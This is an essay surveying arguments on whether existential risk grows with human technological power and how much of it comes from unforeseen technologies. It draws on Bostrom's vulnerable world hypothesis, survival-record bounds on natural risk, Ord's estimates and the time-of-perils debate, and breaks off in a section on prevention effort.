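# Does existential risk grow with human technological power, and does most of it come from technologies not yet known?

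## What Bostrom claimed, and what has been added to it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some of these risks are natural, such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcano eruption. Others, such as nuclear war, are anthropogenic, meaning that they arise from human activity. Most people who study the subject think the anthropogenic risks are now much larger than the natural ones. They disagree about whether the danger will keep growing as technology improves, and about how much of it comes from inventions nobody has thought of yet.

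Much of that argument goes back to one paragraph in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom argues that because humanity has survived natural risks for hundreds of thousands of years, one of them is unlikely to end it in the next hundred. Studies of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions support this. But he notes that we have no comparable record of surviving the threats that people are now creating. He examines particular scenarios and concludes that the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, and that most of the biggest risks seem to depend on future breakthroughs in controlling the external world or human biology. Later writers build on his sentence "As our powers expand, so will the scale of their potential consequences". He adds that these consequences may be intended or unintended,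 good or bad.

### Claims that can come apart

This combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

Humanity's survival record is evidence only about natural risks. Bostrom has no such record to cite for new technologies. Its absence removes one reason for confidence but isn't evidence of danger, since every harmless invention also began without a record. Even if most existential risk comes from human activity, as Bostrom claims, the total risk may be small. Suppose nature had a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity this century, and human activity had a one-in-10,000 chance. Human activity would then account for 99% of existential risk, but the century would still be fairly safe.

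The sentence about expanding powers can be called the scale claim: the size of the possible consequences of human action grows with technological power. Taken literally, this is hard to dispute, but it concerns size, while the level of existential risk is a matter of probability. Rockets can carry warheads, but they could also deflect an asteroid, and Bostrom himself remarks that any state with a space industry could build such a defence. A civilization might therefore grow more powerful while becoming less likely, each year, to do the worst things it is capable of. Once some power is enough to end humanity, more of it cannot make extinction any more complete. The risk then depends on how many ways there are to end humanity, how many people could do it, how likely they are to try or to do it by accident, and what stands in their way, none of which follows from the scale claim.

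Bostrom suspects that existential risk would be low once humanity safely reached technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved. This is partly because few dangerous technologies would be left to discover. By his definition, never reaching maturity is itself an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies of it. He had already concluded in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) that without technology, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe would be nil. Anyone who claims that more technology means more existential risk has to address this or restrict the claim to extinction.

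### The step to unknown technologies

The technologies that Bostrom names in the paragraph are advanced forms of biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (the building of structures atom by atom, perhaps by machines that copy themselves) and machine intelligence. By 2013 people had been writing about all of these for decades. They were anticipated technologies, meaning that somebody had described them but they did not yet exist in the dangerous form. When Bostrom calls the scenarios "speculative", he means that no rigorous method can attach a precise probability to them, although people had already described the mechanisms. Readers can also come away with the idea that most of the danger is hidden, but the paragraph does not say this.

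The stronger view, the unseen-risk claim, is that most existential risk comes from technologies or mechanisms that nobody has identified. Bostrom offers some support for it. Later in the 2013 paper, he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a ruinous one. In 2002, he included "Something unforeseen" in his list of ways humanity might go extinct and said it would be foolish to feel confident that the list was complete.

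Bostrom's list runs roughly from most to least probable, and he placed the catch-all for unforeseen dangers seventh out of eleven. The six items ahead of it are deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, accidental misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered pathogen, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that gets switched off. If the order is right, the catch-all can hold at most a seventh of the total probability, which is far less than "most". He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, so it is weak evidence. Still, showing that most of the danger is unforeseen, and not just some of it, takes a further argument, which the 2013 paragraph does not contain.

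An unforeseen risk is one that nobody has identified. It may already be possible but unnoticed, or it may become possible only through later inventions. Bostrom's 2002 paper has a small-scale example of the first kind. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control used existing tools and unexpectedly produced a mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The atomic bomb was a risk of the second kind in 1900, because the physics behind it was not yet known. If all invention stopped tomorrow, risks that depend on new physics or engineering would never arise, but unnoticed dangers like the mousepox would remain. So a person can believe that much of the risk is still unforeseen without believing that it comes from further progress.

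Bostrom can assign a probability to a danger that nobody has described because he uses probability to mean the confidence a reasonable observer should have on the available evidence. His example is an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. He treats the first atomic test in the same way. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk of its day because the people who had to decide did not know that. Risk in this sense can fall when someone finishes a calculation, even if nothing else changes.

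### Hazard rate, cumulative risk and survival

Whether risk "grows" depends on which quantity one has in mind. The hazard rate, r(t), is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Add it up over all future time and the result is the cumulative risk:

X = ∫ r(t) dt

The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is then e^(−X), because the chance of surviving a very short interval dt is 1 − r(t)dt, and multiplying these chances over all intervals gives the exponential. X is a sum of rates, so it can be larger than 1.

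Bostrom cites the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction probability of 0.1% a year. Over a century X comes to 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, and the chance of extinction is 9.5%. If the rate stays at 0.1% for ever, X grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero, even though the risk in any single year is small. If the rate halves every century, X adds up to only 0.2, and humanity has an 82% chance of lasting indefinitely. If it doubles every century, the chance of surviving the first three centuries is about 50%. The rate can also fall too slowly for humanity to last indefinitely. If the first century adds 0.1 to X, the second half as much as the first, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much and so on, X still grows without limit.

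The same formula shows why humanity's survival record is such good evidence about natural risk. With a natural hazard of 1% per century, X over 200,000 years would be 20, and the chance of surviving would be about two in a billion, so the true rate is presumably far lower. Bostrom pointed out a weakness in this reasoning in 2002. People can only find themselves on a planet where their ancestors survived, however rare such planets may be. He left open how much that should discount the evidence.

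State risks and transition risks add to X in different ways. A state risk, such as the risk from large nuclear arsenals, accumulates for as long as a technology level lasts. Humanity runs a transition risk once, when it moves to a new level. An example is the first nuclear test in 1945, which some feared would ignite the atmosphere. A transition with probability p of catastrophe adds −ln(1 − p) to X, or nearly p when p is small, however long the move takes. Passing quickly through a dangerous level therefore reduces state risk but not transition risk, which may increase if people arrive less prepared.

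### The idea before 2013

The scale claim is older than the term "existential risk". The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a mechanism for it in *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955). He observed that faster machines and communications had expanded the area of human operations more than they had shortened the time they took, because reaction times and habits fix how long people take to do things. For two centuries there was always more room to expand, which relieved the strain, but by 1955 the effects had reached the size of the Earth.

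Von Neumann concluded from this that no single perverse invention was to blame and that the danger of technological power is "intrinsic". He had little hope for bans, because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for long; attempts to keep military science apart from open science had lasted perhaps half a decade. He also thought that the possibilities of nuclear war might give way to "others even more awful". He had in mind deliberate climate control, which could serve as a weapon and which he expected within a few decades, but it did not come. In the same essay he mentioned, as evidence that the climate responds to small influences, that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Although he was as well placed as anyone to see the next danger, he worried about deliberate control of the climate rather than this unintended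 warming. He did write that most first guesses about such changes are wrong.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas was mainly concerned with foresight. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) made an argument that he later developed in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He argued that older ethics could ignore remote consequences because human action did not reach far and nature could absorb it. The effects of modern technology accumulate, and each one changes the situation in which people next act, so past experience is no longer a guide. People therefore know more about how to act than about what their actions will do. Jonas concluded that we have a duty not to endanger humanity's continued existence, and he held that ignorance of the ultimate consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

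Jonas's idea is the closest early relative of the unseen-risk claim, but he was thinking of unforeseen effects of technologies that people already had or could see coming, such as life extension and genetic control. He also did more to illustrate the gap between power and foresight than to show that it widens. Prediction improves as well, and von Neumann had thought that atmospheric science was close to being able to forecast the results of intervention.

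Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shifted attention from how much power technology gives to who holds it. The weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, protected information or large facilities. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, argued that with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, knowledge alone would be enough, so small groups or individuals could do what only states had been able to do. He added that engineered organisms or tiny robots, unlike bombs, might make copies of themselves. He also described how such power builds up through a series of small advances, each sensible on its own. He proposed giving up certain lines of research altogether.

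Joy's argument about access bears on probability in a way that the scale claim does not. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of using some ruinous power, the chance that at least one of them does so within the year is about 63%, even if the power itself has not grown. Joy thought the breakthrough to nanotechnological "assemblers" quite likely within twenty years, but the twenty years passed without it. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's defence of alarmists whose predictions fail: people make a prophecy of doom in order to avert it, and it is unjust to mock them when things turn out better. That defence does not help Joy much, because nobody prevented the assembler; the engineering needed to build it was not developed in that time.

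In his 2002 paper, Bostrom grouped these worries together as existential risks, a term he was the first to define. He stressed that trial and error, which is how societies have learned to handle most hazards, doesn't work for a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. He also argued that defence might lag behind attack, since a destructive self-copying nanorobot looked much easier to build than a worldwide system to stop it. His solution, differential technological development, was less drastic than Joy's. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first.

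The British astronomer Martin Rees added the risk of accidents to that of deliberate harm. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined millions of people, each with a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, and pointed out that a single mistake by one of them would be enough. But he doubted that the world could ever reach that point. He thought that long before then, ordinary people would be able to cause disasters on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks, and that repeated disasters of that size might wear society down until it went backwards. If he is right, growing power could do enormous damage and still stop short of extinction, because the damage would halt the growth. (A society that never recovered would still count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition.) Rees's book of that year gave even odds that present civilization would survive to 2100,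 which is not an estimate of whether the species would survive. The reviewer Crispin Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, was not persuaded even of those odds, and put more faith in human ingenuity once people recognise a problem.

### Five views

Writers have since taken these ideas in five directions. One view is that danger grows with power and that most of the danger is still unknown. A second is that risk rises with technology and then falls, so humanity can expect lasting safety if it survives a limited "time of perils". Tickell's remark leads towards a third, that power brings its own protection because the wealth and knowledge that create new dangers also provide the means of dealing with them. Some people think that artificial intelligence, a known danger, outweighs all the unknown ones. Others think the danger comes mainly from how people govern themselves, compete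 and depend on one another, and only secondarily from their inventions.

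## The view that danger grows with power and is mostly still unseen

Proponents of this view first try to show that nature accounts for little of the danger. They start there because, if natural hazards were likely to wipe out humanity within a few centuries, new inventions could hardly make matters much worse, and people would need many of them for protection. Proponents then argue that continued invention will probably lead to something ruinous, and that nobody may suspect it until scientists have almost discovered it.

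### What the survival record rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, quantified the argument from humanity's survival. They assume that nature has a constant chance μ of ending the species in any year, so the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). They then compare how likely our known survival would be under each value of μ with how likely it would be under a rate of one in 100 million a year, which makes survival almost certain. Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, and they treat any higher rate as ruled out. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so rates between the two are unlikely but possible. Measuring survival from an earlier starting point gives tighter limits on μ.

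| Record of survival | Natural risk almost certainly below | Natural risk probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern human fossils from Ethiopia) | 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year |
| 315,000 years (fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 23,000 a year | 1 in 137,000 a year |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 140,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |

Over a century, these limits range from about 0.01% to about 0.7%. They cover the total risk from all natural causes, including undiscovered ones, because our ancestors lived with those too. So any large unseen dangers are unlikely to be natural ones that have always been there.

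The limits fit what we know of other species and of particular hazards. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth only about once in six million years. Supervolcanic eruptions may happen as often as once in 17,000 years, which would exceed all but the loosest limit if each one caused human extinction. But people in southern Africa seem to have thrived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

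Bostrom's earlier worry about this kind of evidence was that only survivors can look back. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out an example in which each million years brings a 50% chance of a huge eruption and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it. The probability that an eruption happens and humanity survives is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability of no eruption is 0.5, so survivors would have only a one in eleven chance of finding an eruption in their record. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that. For events that nobody could survive, the record would always be empty, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates drawn from it.

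Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could matter by modelling, in four ways, the time a species needs to develop science before it can date its own fossils. In the simplest model, science becomes possible through a single chance step, and the limits in the table loosen by less than a factor of two however rare that step is. If extinction were very frequent, the few lineages that developed science would have done so quickly, and their past would be shorter than ours.

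The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, so that no lineage can develop it much sooner. They find this hard to believe. With one extinction every 10,000 years on average, a species has about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years (they give one in 200 million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument). It would be strange to allow that much luck in survival but none in the timing of language and writing. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

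In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that the record needs no correction. He imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She would conclude from Earth's long history without a fatal eruption that such eruptions are rare, just as anyone who saw a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row would doubt that it can easily land heads. A human has the same facts about the Earth and can add only "I am the human and not the Martian", which carries no information about volcanoes. Thomas says the mistake in the eruption example is to neglect that survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, which cancels the correction. He expects resistance to one premise, that we can reason about chances in the ordinary way without first settling what a person should infer from the fact of existing.

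A third approach, in Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), avoids the dispute by using the dates at which habitable planets form. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most intelligent species would have arisen earlier in the history of the universe than we did. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that such disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. The survivor problem is real in principle, but it seems too small to hide a high natural risk.

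None of this puts a limit on the risk from things our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that these new risks are larger, citing President Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest limit on natural risk. But this compares the worst year of the Cold War with a long-run average. Spread over the eighty years or so since Hiroshima, the same risk comes to 1 in 240,000 a year, above only the tightest limit in the table. The figure of one war in a thousand is also an assumption. The comparison makes it plausible that human activity is now the larger source of extinction risk, but it doesn't show that the gap is enormous or that it will widen.

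### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom looks for a reason to expect inventions worse than the atomic bomb. He develops a comparison he had used six years earlier, in which humanity draws balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible invention or discovery, and it cannot be put back once drawn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because humanity has never been especially careful about what it invents.

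In his main example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea and warning them would have spread it. A government that grasped the danger might have closed every physics department, but people would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In the optimistic version, after the first cities are destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries and execute people on the spot for keeping them. In the pessimistic version, order collapses, and the danger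 returns whenever people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated precisely, it holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach "a set of capabilities" that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features, and today's world has all of them:

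1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global problems of cooperation, above all where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

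The hypothesis is therefore conditional. It doesn't imply that civilization is doomed, because people could change the condition. Bostrom considers doing so through far-reaching surveillance and much stronger global governance. He doesn't say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false.

"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, and it is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza together. Bostrom sets the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and a disaster need not be final to justify them. He mentions a stricter version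 of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but the paper isn't mainly about it.

The choice of threshold matters for the wider argument. The limits on natural risk apply to extinction, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that technological dangers outweigh natural ones less clearly when the threshold is lowered to devastation. Devastation also falls far short of extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. A person could therefore accept the vulnerable world hypothesis in full and still think human extinction very unlikely.

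### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classifies the ways a technology could cause devastation. In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as easy nuclear bombs, destruction becomes so easy that the "apocalyptic residual" is enough to cause it. These are the people who would destroy a city if it were easy and whom no punishment would deter. He thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The harder a weapon is to make, the more damage each use must do for the world to be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a germ that killed billions, a single success would cause devastation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

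Bostrom argues that better morals would not help much with this type, because nobody knows how deadly such a technology would be. He suggests that it might about as easily let an average person kill one million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is then uncertain by about four orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing attackers is a change of only 0.3 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it would remove roughly 0.3/4, or 8%, of the risk. Bostrom's own estimate of the reduction is 5 or 10%.

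In a Type-2a vulnerability, ordinary leaders have strong reasons to act destructively. For example, two hostile nuclear powers might each be able to wipe out the other's weapons by firing first. Neither wants a war, but each fears being hit first if it waits. Missile submarines helped prevent this in the Cold War because they were hard to find, and a technology that made them easy to track could bring the problem back.

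In Type-2b cases, many more people share the blame. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, the world might be heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. Each driver would do no noticeable harm alone and would have a reason to keep driving.

A Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that even careful and cooperative people would cause. For example, a physics experiment might unexpectedly set off a process that converts the whole planet into another form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. Before the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, assuming that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom remarks that we may be lucky that they got this calculation wrong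 and not the earlier one about igniting the atmosphere.

A Type-0 danger is a transition risk, while an open Type-1 vulnerability is a state risk that lasts until someone finds a protection or society changes. The hypothesis could be true even if nobody invents anything that would surprise people today, because the typology's first-strike and warming examples require only familiar machines in somewhat worse circumstances.

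### What a clean record shows

The harmless balls that people have already drawn offer some reassurance. Suppose that each draw has the same unknown chance p of being black, independently of the others, and that n draws have all been harmless. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives it at least a 5% chance is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 1,000 harmless draws, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%.

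If p were 0.3%, any 1,000 draws, past or future, would have a 5% chance of being harmless, so the next 1,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one black ball. This is the worst case that the record doesn't rule out, not a forecast. A forecast would also depend on how likely the different values of p seemed before the drawing began.

A common choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next m draws are all harmless is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If n and m are both 1,000, this is 1,001/2,001, so the chance of drawing a black ball is about one half. But the uniform prior is an odd starting point, because it means being 99% sure, before any evidence, that more than one invention in a hundred is ruinous. It also rules out p being exactly zero. Using it therefore assumes that endless drawing must end in disaster, which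 is much of what the vulnerable world hypothesis asserts. Other priors give very different answers from the same record.

| Assumption about p before any draws | Chance of a black ball in draws 1,001 to 2,000 |
|---|---|
| None; p set at the 95% upper bound | 95% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 50% |
| Spread evenly over powers of ten, from one in a million up to 1 | 11% |
| A 50% chance that there are no black balls, otherwise uniform | 0.05% |

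A clean record of this length is therefore compatible with both near-certain disaster and almost perfect safety. It can't support Bostrom's remark that we have just been lucky, because a civilization drawing from an urn with no black balls would have the same record. It also does little to support optimism, unless there was already some reason to think the urn might be safe.

The answer also depends on what counts as a draw. Bostrom uses "technology" in the broadest sense, to include scientific ideas, ways of organising people and even ideologies. Civilization is about 10,000 years old. If each year is a draw, the uniform prior gives the next century a 1% chance of a black ball. If each invention is a draw, and the next century brings as many inventions as all of history before it, the chance is 50%. Splitting every invention into ten smaller ones makes no difference, since past and future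 draws both multiply by ten.

Perhaps only some kinds of invention could ever be black, such as those that release new forms of energy or things that copy themselves. If so, the plough and the printing press are not evidence about the risk. If only 20 draws so far are relevant, the uniform prior gives a 19% chance that at least one of the next five is black. A ball's colour is also not always clear when it is drawn, so some inventions counted as harmless may not be. Scientists recognised that a nuclear war might darken and chill the whole planet only in the early 1980s, nearly forty years after the first bomb.

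The upper bound also assumes that draws are independent. Bostrom says that in a more realistic urn, elastic bands would join some of the balls, so that pulling one out drags others with it. If 1,000 inventions belong to ten families that are each safe or dangerous as a whole, the record contains only ten draws, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% per invention to about 26% per family. The urn would also be long and narrow, because some inventions have to come before others. If the balls get darker further down, the harmless ones drawn so far came from the safer end. The balls might also have textures that hint at their colour, which would let people avoid some of them or draw an antidote first. But many people would be reaching in at once, so one person's caution might achieve very little.

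The simple urn model doesn't imply that danger grows over time. If p stays the same and people draw at a steady pace, the hazard rate is constant, so no century is more dangerous than the one before. For the hazard rate to rise, people must draw faster or p must increase as they draw more balls.

### Extrapolating from the known risks

*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) offers some evidence that danger grows with technological power. It starts from estimates in *The Precipice*, where the philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal judgment of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put asteroids and comets at 1 in 1,000,000, supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and artificial intelligence whose aims conflict with ours at 1 in 10.

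The ancient risks in this list are the smallest, the risks that arrived in the twentieth century are larger, and those that still depended on future technology when Ord wrote are the largest. Extending this pattern, Dickens argues that if each new wave of technology has brought greater dangers than the last, inventions nobody has thought of may bring even greater ones, and a forecast based only on known risks will be too low. On a naive extrapolation, the hazard rate would keep rising until a catastrophe happens.

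He supports this with a historical test taken from Ord. If someone had asked the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the following century, they would have missed nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would also have missed engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. Global warming was not yet a recognised danger, although a scientist had raised the possibility in 1896. The list would have left out nearly everything that Ord now rates highly, and there is little reason to expect a list made today to be complete.

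The test is good evidence that lists of dangers go out of date, but weaker evidence that the danger is growing. Among the risks that people create, the more recently recognised ones do not look consistently larger. Researchers were seriously discussing artificial intelligence in the 1950s, before anyone demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s, yet Ord rates artificial intelligence as three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Climate change became widely recognised as a risk only in the 1980s, and he rates it no higher than nuclear war.

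The pattern holds better when the risks are sorted by when they become possible. But that order puts the dangers with the least evidence at the top, and Dickens himself says that poorly understood risks may only look larger. He is at most 50% confident in the argument. Ord did not extend the trend. He gave unforeseen risks from human activity a 1 in 30 chance, partly because he expects humanity to be taking more care by the time they arrive. That is about a sixth of the total when the estimates in his table are added up.

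### Dangers that only knowledge reveals

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing and artificial intelligence, tries to explain how an enormous danger could exist without anyone suspecting it, which even a perfect trend line would not do. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) describes a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium. A thin coat of magnesium oxide covers each grain and keeps it from reacting. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants have never seen a fire, and the idea of one would strike them as absurd.

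Then their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark, which ignites a few grains through the coating. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and take its oxygen, so the fire feeds on a gas that puts out other fires, and it spreads across the sands and consumes everything in its path. Until then, the inhabitants' ignorance of chemistry had been the planet's main protection. They might have made thousands of harmless inventions without learning anything about fire from them. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry and says someone should do the detailed calculations.

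One might object that such a planet would have burned long ago, since a meteorite or a bolt of lightning could have done what the chemists did. Nielsen considers a general form of this objection. People sometimes argue that ice-nine, the fictional form of water that freezes all the water it touches, cannot exist because it would already have formed by chance. He replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling would try only a minute fraction of them, but someone who understands water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangement.

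The reply works better for ice-nine than for his own planet, where catastrophe requires only a hot enough accident in a place with a trace of oxygen. But the reply still matters, because humanity's long survival is evidence about what nature does by chance, and much weaker evidence about what people might do with the same materials once they know what to look for.

Nielsen calls these dangers "recipes for ruin". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines them most fully, as simple and cheap recipes that one person or a small group, with typical education and resources, could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. This is close to Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on the world around it. A germ that would devastate one population may be harmless to one with immunity, and long-range missiles would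 be less dangerous if the world had already built an effective shield. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it is extremely difficult to defend against, no matter what else people have invented. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be dominant, though he considers it implausible. He is more worried about self-copying machines or organisms that are easy to make and hard to stop.

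No such recipe is known today, and the nearest real case is the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, was certain that it would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy and knew explosives well, but nothing in that experience suggested that bringing two lumps of metal together could destroy a city. Nielsen also points out that a kilotonne of explosive yield is about 4 trillion joules, which would cost only about $50,000 as electricity at wholesale prices. Nuclear weapons are out of most people's reach because fissile material is hard to get, and no general principle guarantees that every future weapon will have a bottleneck like that.

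Thought experiments of this kind can show that a hidden danger is possible, but not how probable it is. Nielsen believes that people are likely to discover recipes for ruin one day if research continues under present institutions. He doesn't argue for this in detail because he thinks the belief rests on intuitions that take thousands of hours of training to acquire. He suggests that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much lies hidden in matter. That may be true, but their training could also mislead them, because a scientific education spends much more time on surprises that turned out to be real, such as the chain reaction, than on alarming possibilities that came to nothing.

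More recently, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true or false, and treats the answer as something that changes with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not have ended humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could have, by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups at far lower cost. On this account, the danger has grown since 1960 mainly because destruction has become cheaper. He illustrates the idea with a graph in which the power to help and the power to harm both rise as understanding deepens, but he calls it an aid to intuition and says that very different stories are possible.

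## The view that risk rises with technology and then falls

Many people who accept that technology has made the world more dangerous expect the danger to pass. In the 1990s, the astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the "time of perils", which became its usual name. He imagined intelligent creatures on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some civilizations limit what their members may do and "safely pass through" this period, while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit likewise thought that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous, and that those who survived them could spread across the galaxy.

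Ord dates the start of the dangerous period to the first nuclear test in 1945. He thinks it must end within a few centuries, because humanity cannot survive such high risk for long. At his estimate of a one in six risk per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting another thousand years. That is a good reason to expect the period to be short, but it could end in catastrophe rather than safety.

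The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He doubts the hypothesis and argues that if it is false, reducing today's risk is worth far less than its advocates think. For example, if the risk were 20% a century for three centuries and 1% a century from then on, humanity would have a 51% chance of surviving the perils. If it did, it would last another hundred centuries on average.

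### Maturity, space and wisdom

Bostrom expects a technologically mature humanity to have few dangerous technologies left to find, to have settlements beyond one planet, and to be better at foreseeing the results of its actions.

Once a civilization has discovered almost every possible technology, there is little danger that it will discover another catastrophic one. But it would still possess nearly every dangerous technology that can exist, and would have to live with them permanently. These might include a cheap way for a single person to kill billions. Running out of discoveries therefore lowers only the transition risks, and the state risks would have to fall for some other reason.

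Settlements in space could be that reason, because a disaster on one planet would leave people alive on another. If two self-sufficient settlements each have a 10% chance of destruction in a century, and the disasters are independent, the chance of losing both in the same century is 1%. If whatever destroys one also destroys the other, the chance is still 10%. Ord himself notes that settlement protects only against disasters that strike planets independently, and that distance would probably not protect a settlement from a hostile artificial intelligence. It would protect against asteroids, but they are already among the smallest risks on his list. Thorstad is unconvinced that space settlement will bring risk down soon enough. The hypothesis needs risk to fall within a few centuries, and a Martian town that depends on supplies from Earth would not survive for long without them.

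Sagan, Bostrom and Ord all suggest in some form that humanity's power has outpaced its wisdom, and that the risk will fall when wisdom catches up. Thorstad objects that nobody has made this argument precise. Its supporters would need to explain what the wisdom consists of, why it should start growing faster than power when it has not done so before, and why it should reduce the risk to almost nothing rather than just halve it. We know of no older civilization that has matured, whereas adolescents usually grow up among adults, which weakens the common comparison of humanity to a reckless adolescent.

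### More effort by the time it is needed

A more concrete version of the argument is that people will be working much harder on prevention by the time new dangers arrive. Ord relied on this version when he estimated unforeseen risks.

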